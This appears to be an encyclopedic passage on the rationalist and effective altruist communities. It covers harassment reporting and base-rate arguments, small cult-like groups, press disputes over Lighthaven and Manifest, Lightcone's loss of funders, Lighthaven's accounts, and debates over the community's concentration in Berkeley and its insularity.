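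Some of the replies were as dismissive as their critics said. One user wrote that minimising and denying were appropriate responses to slander. Another compared calls for an inquiry to conspiracy theories about child abuse by Democratic Party staff. A more sympathetic commenter considered writing a full history of abuse in the community, but said people had avoided doing so because they expected journalists to use it against them. If so, newcomers who wanted to judge the risk had to rely mainly on hostile articles and old forum threads.

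Angela Pang, whom Huet had interviewed about an assault, joined the discussion on the EA Forum. She said Wise had treated her respectfully and had wanted to ban the man, though Pang had hoped for other options too. She complained much more about parts of the rationalist community, where she thought a lack of moderation emboldened abusers.

### Base rates and the sex ratio

Huet gave no figures for comparable groups, and her critics argued that without them nobody could tell whether rationalists were worse than other people. This is a fair objection to the parts of the article that blame the community's beliefs for abuse. If software engineers or academics harass women just as often, fear of an AI catastrophe is a poor explanation. The objection doesn't apply to CFAR's mishandling of a complaint, which is clear without a comparison.

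Another commenter argued that comparisons would be misleading anyway, because victims underreport assault and many leave or never join. Someone replied that underreporting affects every group, so it distorts a comparison only if it is worse in one group than in the other. Women who never joined do not affect the rate, but leaving out those who quit after being harassed would make it look too low.

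One LessWrong user tried to work out how the shortage of women would, on its own, affect a woman's risk of harassment. If 1 percent of men harass women, a gathering of 900 men and 100 women has 9 harassers, while a gathering of 500 men and 500 women has 5. If each harasser targets one woman, a woman's risk is 9 percent in the first gathering and 1 percent in the second. In general, if a share *p* of men harass and women make up a share *w* of the group, there are *p*(1 − *w*)/*w* harassers for each woman.

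In this example, women in a mostly male group can face much more harassment even if its men are no more likely to harass than men elsewhere. For the risk to be equal, the men in the mostly male group would have to be one ninth as likely to harass.

The size of the effect depends on the assumptions, and the 1 percent is only an illustration. TIME cited a 2020 survey in which more than 70 percent of effective altruists were men. At 70 percent, 1,000 people would include seven harassers and 300 women, making the risk 2.3 times that in a balanced group instead of nine times. The calculation also assumes that each harasser targets a fixed number of women, however many are present. If he harassed every woman there, each woman would face nine harassers in the first gathering and five in the second, a ratio of 1.8.

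The commenter did not claim that the men were average. Social clumsiness and a taste for breaking norms might make them worse than average, while shyness and high moral standards might make them better. A woman deciding whether to attend a party would want to know her own risk, whatever caused it. The calculation also leaves out what happens after she complains, which was central to Huet's argument.

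Residents of the San Francisco house had already shown how a base rate can mislead. In a shared document about the accusation, one of them estimated that between 1 and 10 percent of people had committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27 and 96 percent. Those figures fit a house of about 31 people and give the chance that at least one of them had committed assault if all were picked at random from the population. But the residents had to judge a particular man, and the calculation left out the accusations two women had made against him.

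### Members who cannot afford to leave

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, is the most detailed inquiry by an insider. It draws on interviews with ten people connected to small groups that had gone badly wrong. The groups included Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Dill, and Leverage Research, an organisation whose work on psychology drifted into the occult. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have links to six violent deaths. Brennan is a rationalist and knew several of the interviewees, which gave the inquiry unusual access but made it somewhat less detached.

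Most members of these groups were in precarious positions. Some were mentally ill, traumatised or unemployed, and some could barely pay for a place to sleep in the Bay Area. People in such positions are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people could have very different experiences of the same organisation, partly because some felt secure enough to push back or leave. Leverage housed its researchers together and provided their meals, transport and therapy, and some felt helpless after they left.

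Making a complaint could do a person serious harm, partly because rooms and jobs in Berkeley often came through friends. One woman told TIME that after she accused a man of sexual coercion, her friends broke with her in similarly worded messages. That would be painful even for someone with savings and a career elsewhere, but a newcomer on a short grant might also lose the people who would have found her the next room or job.

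Poverty alone did not make a group abusive. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and his housemates helped him learn to program. Brennan found that groups with practical work to do, such as writing software, tended to stay healthy, while those that spent many hours analysing one another's minds often did not. Brennan also connected the danger to AI, because many people believe that AI may soon destroy humanity but lack the skills to work on the problem. Some drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits, and the unluckiest end up in a group that promises to make them capable of helping.

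One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about. Brennan thought this was possible and could not rule it out from ten interviews.

### Lighthaven in the news

Later coverage shifted from the treatment of women to the community's ideas and guests. The New Yorker published *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a profile of the scene, in March 2024. A member who recommended it on the EA Forum called it honest, balanced and even funny. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, objected that it focused on the people at the expense of their ideas.

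The Guardian's coverage was far more hostile. In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported on Lighthaven and on Manifest, a festival held there for about 600 people interested in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They drew partly on a court filing in which FTX's bankruptcy estate sought to recover nearly $5 million. The estate alleged that in the summer of 2022 FTX's foundation had sent $1 million towards the deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, as a loan that Lightcone never repaid.

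Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into the purchase. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by an attendee, lists his other objections, which were that he was not the registered agent of the company that owned the property, that the company belonged to CFAR and not to Lightcone, and that he had never received the reporters' request for comment. According to Quillette, the Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections. An EA Forum commenter checked the article against the filing and found that the article's account of the money broadly matched the estate's allegations. The headline, however, stated as fact that Bankman-Fried had funded "a group with racist ties".

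The errors about ownership had little bearing on the Guardian's other charge, that Manifest had given a platform to people with racist or eugenicist views. Its examples included the writer Richard Hanania, who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s, and Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote a paper defending eugenics. Quillette's writer replied that Hanania had apologised and changed his views, and that Anomaly used "eugenics" to mean voluntary choices such as screening embryos.

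Austin Chen, one of the organisers, answered in *Why so many racists at Manifest?* (2024) that he had invited about 40 of the 60 special guests. He chose people who were notable and had something interesting to say, and did not endorse all their opinions. Months earlier, he and his colleagues had worried that too many controversial guests would keep reasonable people away, and he had tried to balance them with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". They also hired security guards and kept a short list of people barred for past misconduct in the rationalist and EA communities.

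Chen's fear about who would stay away had some basis. A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank replied that he would normally have been enthusiastic about Manifest but avoided it because of such guests. Another attendee said that arguing with people like Hanania had enriched his intellectual life, and that he would rather lose the forecaster than let him decide who came.

A commenter writing on Lightcone's behalf said that Lighthaven would rent space to almost anyone who paid enough, and that it had made money from the Manifest festival. The commenter thought the festival had been great but did not endorse every tenant. The commenter also expected that Lighthaven might one day host retreats for teams building more powerful AI, though the commenter condemned their work more than almost anyone else's.

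## The break with funders and the argument over a Berkeley bubble, from 2023 on

Lightcone needed Lighthaven's paying tenants because it had lost most of its donors. In 2022 it had three large funders: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, explained how Lightcone had lost two of them and how the third had shrunk. He was asking the public for $3 million and had about $200,000 in the bank, so he had an incentive to say that the funders had left for reasons unrelated to the quality of his work. Open Philanthropy staff have confirmed parts of his account and qualified others.

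### Repaying FTX

FTX's bankruptcy estate sought nearly $5 million from Lightcone. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what the Future Fund had given it, and spent another 15 percent on lawyers. Those figures imply grants of around $3.4 million and legal fees of about $500,000. Habryka wrote that the case took most of his energy in 2023.

Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. When the fund recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn now expects to pay only half of it, until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million. Lightcone must win about $2.6 million in recommendations before it receives the full amount again. The fund also asks its advisers to recuse themselves when they are friends with an applicant, and about half of them have had to do so for Lightcone.

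Treating the three funders as equal, Habryka reckoned that he had lost two thirds of his 2022 funding and that the debt to Tallinn took half of the rest, leaving a sixth. Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Some of that was probably by choice, since closing the offices saved about $1.4 million a year. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave $1 million in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

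### Good Ventures withdraws

Open Philanthropy began to pull back before its funder did. By Habryka's account, it kept him waiting six months in 2023 and then told him it would pay for LessWrong but none of Lightcone's other projects.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. It wrote that it had expanded too fast and that each new area took time and energy its leaders did not have. It apologised to the groups affected, said the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and took responsibility for the choice, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made.

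The statement did not list the sub-causes. Readers on the EA Forum worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Habryka learned from an email and from talk in the community that "rationality community building" was another. As he understood the rule, Good Ventures would refuse a grant to an organisation that did almost any such work, even if the reason for the grant was something else.

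Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, replied on the forum that he agreed with "non-trivial" and that "huge" was a judgement call.

It is less certain that Lightcone would otherwise have kept its funding. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 who it thought were doing promising work, and asked what had helped them get there. From the 2020 answers, it estimated that a unit of impact cost $46 at LessWrong, $88 at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants, thought LessWrong had done a great deal for AI safety. But he warned that the surveys were poor at detecting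 harm, because they went to people who had mostly benefited. He also guessed that the returns to extra spending fell faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, and he had no strong view of Lightcone's other projects. Still, he thought people who shared Lightcone's aims could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation. According to Rose, Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to renew its support when Good Ventures settled the matter.

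### What Moskovitz said

Moskovitz spent hours on the EA Forum answering critics, especially Habryka. He objected when people reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. He wrote that his attention, energy and political influence were scarcer than his money, and that every controversial grant used some of them up. In 2019 his foundation had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney. Many people in the city then held Moskovitz responsible for Boudin, although he hadn't voted for him.

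Moskovitz's quarrel with the rationalists was about decoupling, the habit of judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. He thought this had become a purity test that let in people with fringe views if they had been right about one unpopular thing. He was tired of finding that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. A commenter guessed that he meant Hanania's appearance at Manifest, and objected that the festival was no more a rationalist event than an EA one. Moskovitz replied that rationalist norms made such guests acceptable even in other people's spaces.

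He first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but he could not tell when a project applied whether it would later trouble him. He chose a broad exclusion instead and accepted that he would miss some good opportunities.

Habryka asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on the risk from AI, which both men cared about. He thought that a rule against a whole community would teach researchers to avoid unpopular conclusions. He also argued that the community's openness to strange questions had attracted Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted this and suggested that Habryka treat the loss of a major donor as evidence about how attractive his ideas were. Habryka conceded that he should learn something like that from the loss. He also told Moskovitz that he thought the foundation's grants did more harm than good overall, so more money for Lightcone would not have ended the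 argument.

They agreed that the field had relied too heavily on one donor. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems to bring in others, and Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Someone proposed that Good Ventures give a lump sum to an independent grantmaker and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once suggested the same thing, but his staff had told him critics would blame him for the grants anyway.

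Habryka returned to the subject in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions, so a project had to look safe at a glance. If his dates are right, the change came before the Guardian's report on Lighthaven. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to send a speaker but wrote a reply, which the hosts read at the end.

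Listeners disagreed about whether this was fair to Moskovitz. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener thought Habryka's version left out a moral reason, which was that Moskovitz felt responsible for what his money did and had no time to check it. Another called the episode a "self-indulgent whinge" that could by itself explain why the funders had lost interest.

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider research on digital minds. It would also look case by case at some right-of-centre AI policy and at broad research on humanity's future. He did not mention rationality community building, and a few months later Habryka still believed that Lightcone was on a blacklist.

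The break only partly divided the two movements. Moskovitz said that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka and disagreed with him. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the EA community, funded Lightcone in 2025. One forum user had never seen anyone except Habryka complain about Moskovitz, while a former critic of Open Philanthropy had heard grantees complain about it for years. These views come from funders, staff and frequent posters, so they give little idea of how many ordinary rationalists stopped thinking of themselves as effective altruists.

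### Lighthaven's accounts

Lighthaven was the boom's most visible legacy. Lightcone bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. By Habryka's account, FTX had encouraged him to expand aggressively, so he had not planned for the campus to cover its costs. He expected to need about $1 million a year in donations to keep it open.

Both the number of customers and the cost of running the building were higher than he had expected. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

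| | 2024 forecast | 2024 actual | 2025 forecast | 2025 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Mortgage interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Revenue beat the forecast in both years, by $800,000 and then $600,000. Running costs also exceeded their forecast, by $800,000 and then $1 million. Some of the extra spending went on improvements, which may bring in more business later, but the campus had still not broken even.

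Lightcone asked organisers from groups it knew well for the most they would pay, then charged them halfway between that figure and the extra cost of hosting their event. On average they named about twice the cost, so an event that cost Lightcone $100 to host would be worth $200 to its organiser, who would pay $150. From this Habryka estimated that Lighthaven was worth about a third more to its customers than they paid. The estimate may be too low, because organisers could reduce their bill by naming a lower figure. But it measures only what the venue was worth to organisers, many of whom were spending donors' money.

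Lightcone could not make the $1 million mortgage interest payment due in November 2024 and negotiated a delay until March, which left it with two payments to make in 2025. Habryka warned that missing them would mean something close to bankruptcy. He offered donors T-shirts, plaques and named benches, and raised the price of a bench from $1,000 to $2,000 because he was running out of them. One supporter gave $150,000 and had a garden named after him.

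The appeal worked, and Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations in 2025: $400,000 to cover Lighthaven's shortfall, $1 million for the late interest payment and $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects. It needed about $2 million for 2026. Habryka said that if he raised less than $1.4 million, he would probably close the organisation and start selling the campus.

### Older complaints about Berkeley

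As Lightcone's costs became tied to a single property, some rationalists asked whether the community should be so concentrated in Berkeley. The complaint predated the boom. In 2018, a community organiser in Vancouver wrote *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, which gathers stories of groups that had lost their leaders to the Bay Area.

Melbourne had the strongest rationalist community outside the Bay until a whole generation of its members left at once. Seattle lost at least six people, including some organisers, in under two years, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer from the New York group, said that group had collapsed for years because most of its leading members had moved to Berkeley. It had then almost lost its only meeting space when two more people left.

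The organiser argued that experienced people were moving to Berkeley faster than other cities could train replacements. Berkeley relied on those cities for recruits, so it would decline too if enough of their groups collapsed. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and the Melbourne and Seattle groups had recovered by the time of writing. Rationalist groups had also lost organisers to EA without those organisers moving away.

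Immigration rules kept most of the Vancouver group from moving away, but members still became dispirited after coming back from CFAR workshops convinced that real rationalist life existed only in Berkeley. A commenter told the group's organiser that people in Berkeley had the same slump after workshops, and that the thriving community the organiser imagined elsewhere did not exist.

In the autumn of 2020, after months of pandemic and wildfire, LessWrong users discussed moving the whole hub. One participant thought the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways and recommended cheaper cities such as Phoenix, where a housing cost index was a fifth of Berkeley's. The same participant admitted to being too attached to a group house to leave. The model for the move was the Free State Project, in which libertarians promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 of them had signed, though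 perhaps 50 signatures would be enough for the rationalists.

This participant also made the best case for staying. MIRI could more easily persuade a programmer to move to the Bay than to Phoenix, effective altruists could meet professors from Berkeley and Stanford, and an occasional LessWrong reader was more likely to live nearby already. If the organisations stayed and everyone else left, the community would split in two. Others simply liked the East Bay. One had lived in North Oakland for six years and had paid more than $1,000 a month in rent during only one of those years.

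Habryka and some friends looked at Moraga, a suburb beyond the Berkeley hills. The houses had about two bedrooms each and stood roughly five times as far apart as in Berkeley, with no pavements between them. The group concluded that people without cars would hardly see one another. MIRI seriously considered moving to Canada or New Hampshire but stayed.

### Who is missing from the room

A few years later, another LessWrong user drew a harsher lesson from MIRI's search. The writer shared the community's fears about AI but thought its members had chosen their home for comfort. In a thread of about 160 comments, people had discussed walks, ticks and mosquitoes, but almost nobody had asked whom they would never meet if they lived in Berkeley. The writer named conservatives, judges, regulators and financiers, who can block or pass the laws the field wants, and said that people in Berkeley could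 lose friends for treating a conservative as an equal.

The writer thought some of these people were natural allies. Classical liberals distrust any power that nobody can remove, and a superintelligent AI could become one. Yudkowsky had been a guest on EconTalk, a podcast with many such listeners, and gave his usual account of AI destroying humanity. The writer thought he should instead have warned them that AI could become an unaccountable ruler. The writer also believed that Boston would offer better contacts, and that the field should at least make someone responsible for finding allies outside its own circle.

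The charge of blindness is slightly overstated, since the 2020 participant who proposed New Hampshire listed its influence in presidential elections and its 20,000 libertarians among its attractions. Good Ventures restricted right-of-centre policy grants wherever the applicant lived, so distance from Berkeley is not the only obstacle to working with conservatives.

The community's ideas reached a wide audience, but this did not necessarily win it political allies. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, and reported that it had more than nine million views and that the US vice-president had read it. Habryka had argued months earlier that Lightcone was well placed to talk to a conservative administration because it had never been close to either party. When Lightcone built another website, for a report on reforming the Democratic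 Party, the report's team asked Lightcone to state that hiring it did not imply support for its philosophy.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Ford, 2025) examined how the same closeness affects research. It appeared in Transformer, an online publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million to AI work since January 2024. Ford described a field in which researchers, funders and company staff share offices and friends, and often date one another. She worried that they could mistake agreement for truth.

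Some of the evidence comes from academics who work on the same problems. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, kept reinventing methods their field already had. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language experiments of half a century ago, in which scientists hoping to find language read too much into the apes' behaviour. These researchers wanted stricter experiments because they took the danger of scheming seriously.

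Ford also gave the case for working outside universities. Academic departments cannot afford to train the largest models, and companies may block papers that embarrass them. Independent nonprofits avoid that censorship, pay more than a doctoral stipend, and can publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Hiring a friend also saves the time an employer would spend investigating a stranger.

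Speed explains only some of the isolation. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in academic venues. Some were too busy, some didn't know how to write academic papers, and some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A faster journal would not help a researcher who sees no need for outside readers. Moving away from Berkeley might not help much either, since Ford found the same habits in London.

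By 2026 the worry had spread from research to politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discussed an attack partly inspired by writings about AI doom. It suggested that such violence was a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

### After the conference

In December 2025 a rationalist organiser from Boston wrote an essay making a more modest argument against moving to Berkeley. The organiser often worked at Lighthaven events and had watched visitors fall in love with the place. The essay describes a man, a composite of several such visitors, who goes to a conference there, talks late into the night with people who feel like instant friends, and moves to Berkeley for more of the same. He then finds that half of those friends live in Austin, Seattle or New York. The others have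 jobs, some live an hour away, and he no longer gets catered lunches.

The organiser had done much the same thing, moving to Boston in November 2019 after meeting people from there at a gathering in New York. The move came a few months before the pandemic, and the organiser still thought it an excellent decision. The writer was also selling tickets to the New York gathering that month, and so had a reason to promote the East Coast. But the writer concedes that Berkeley has more rationalists than anywhere else and that moving there suits some people, and advises anyone tempted to move by a good weekend at Lighthaven to find out first where the people they talked to live.
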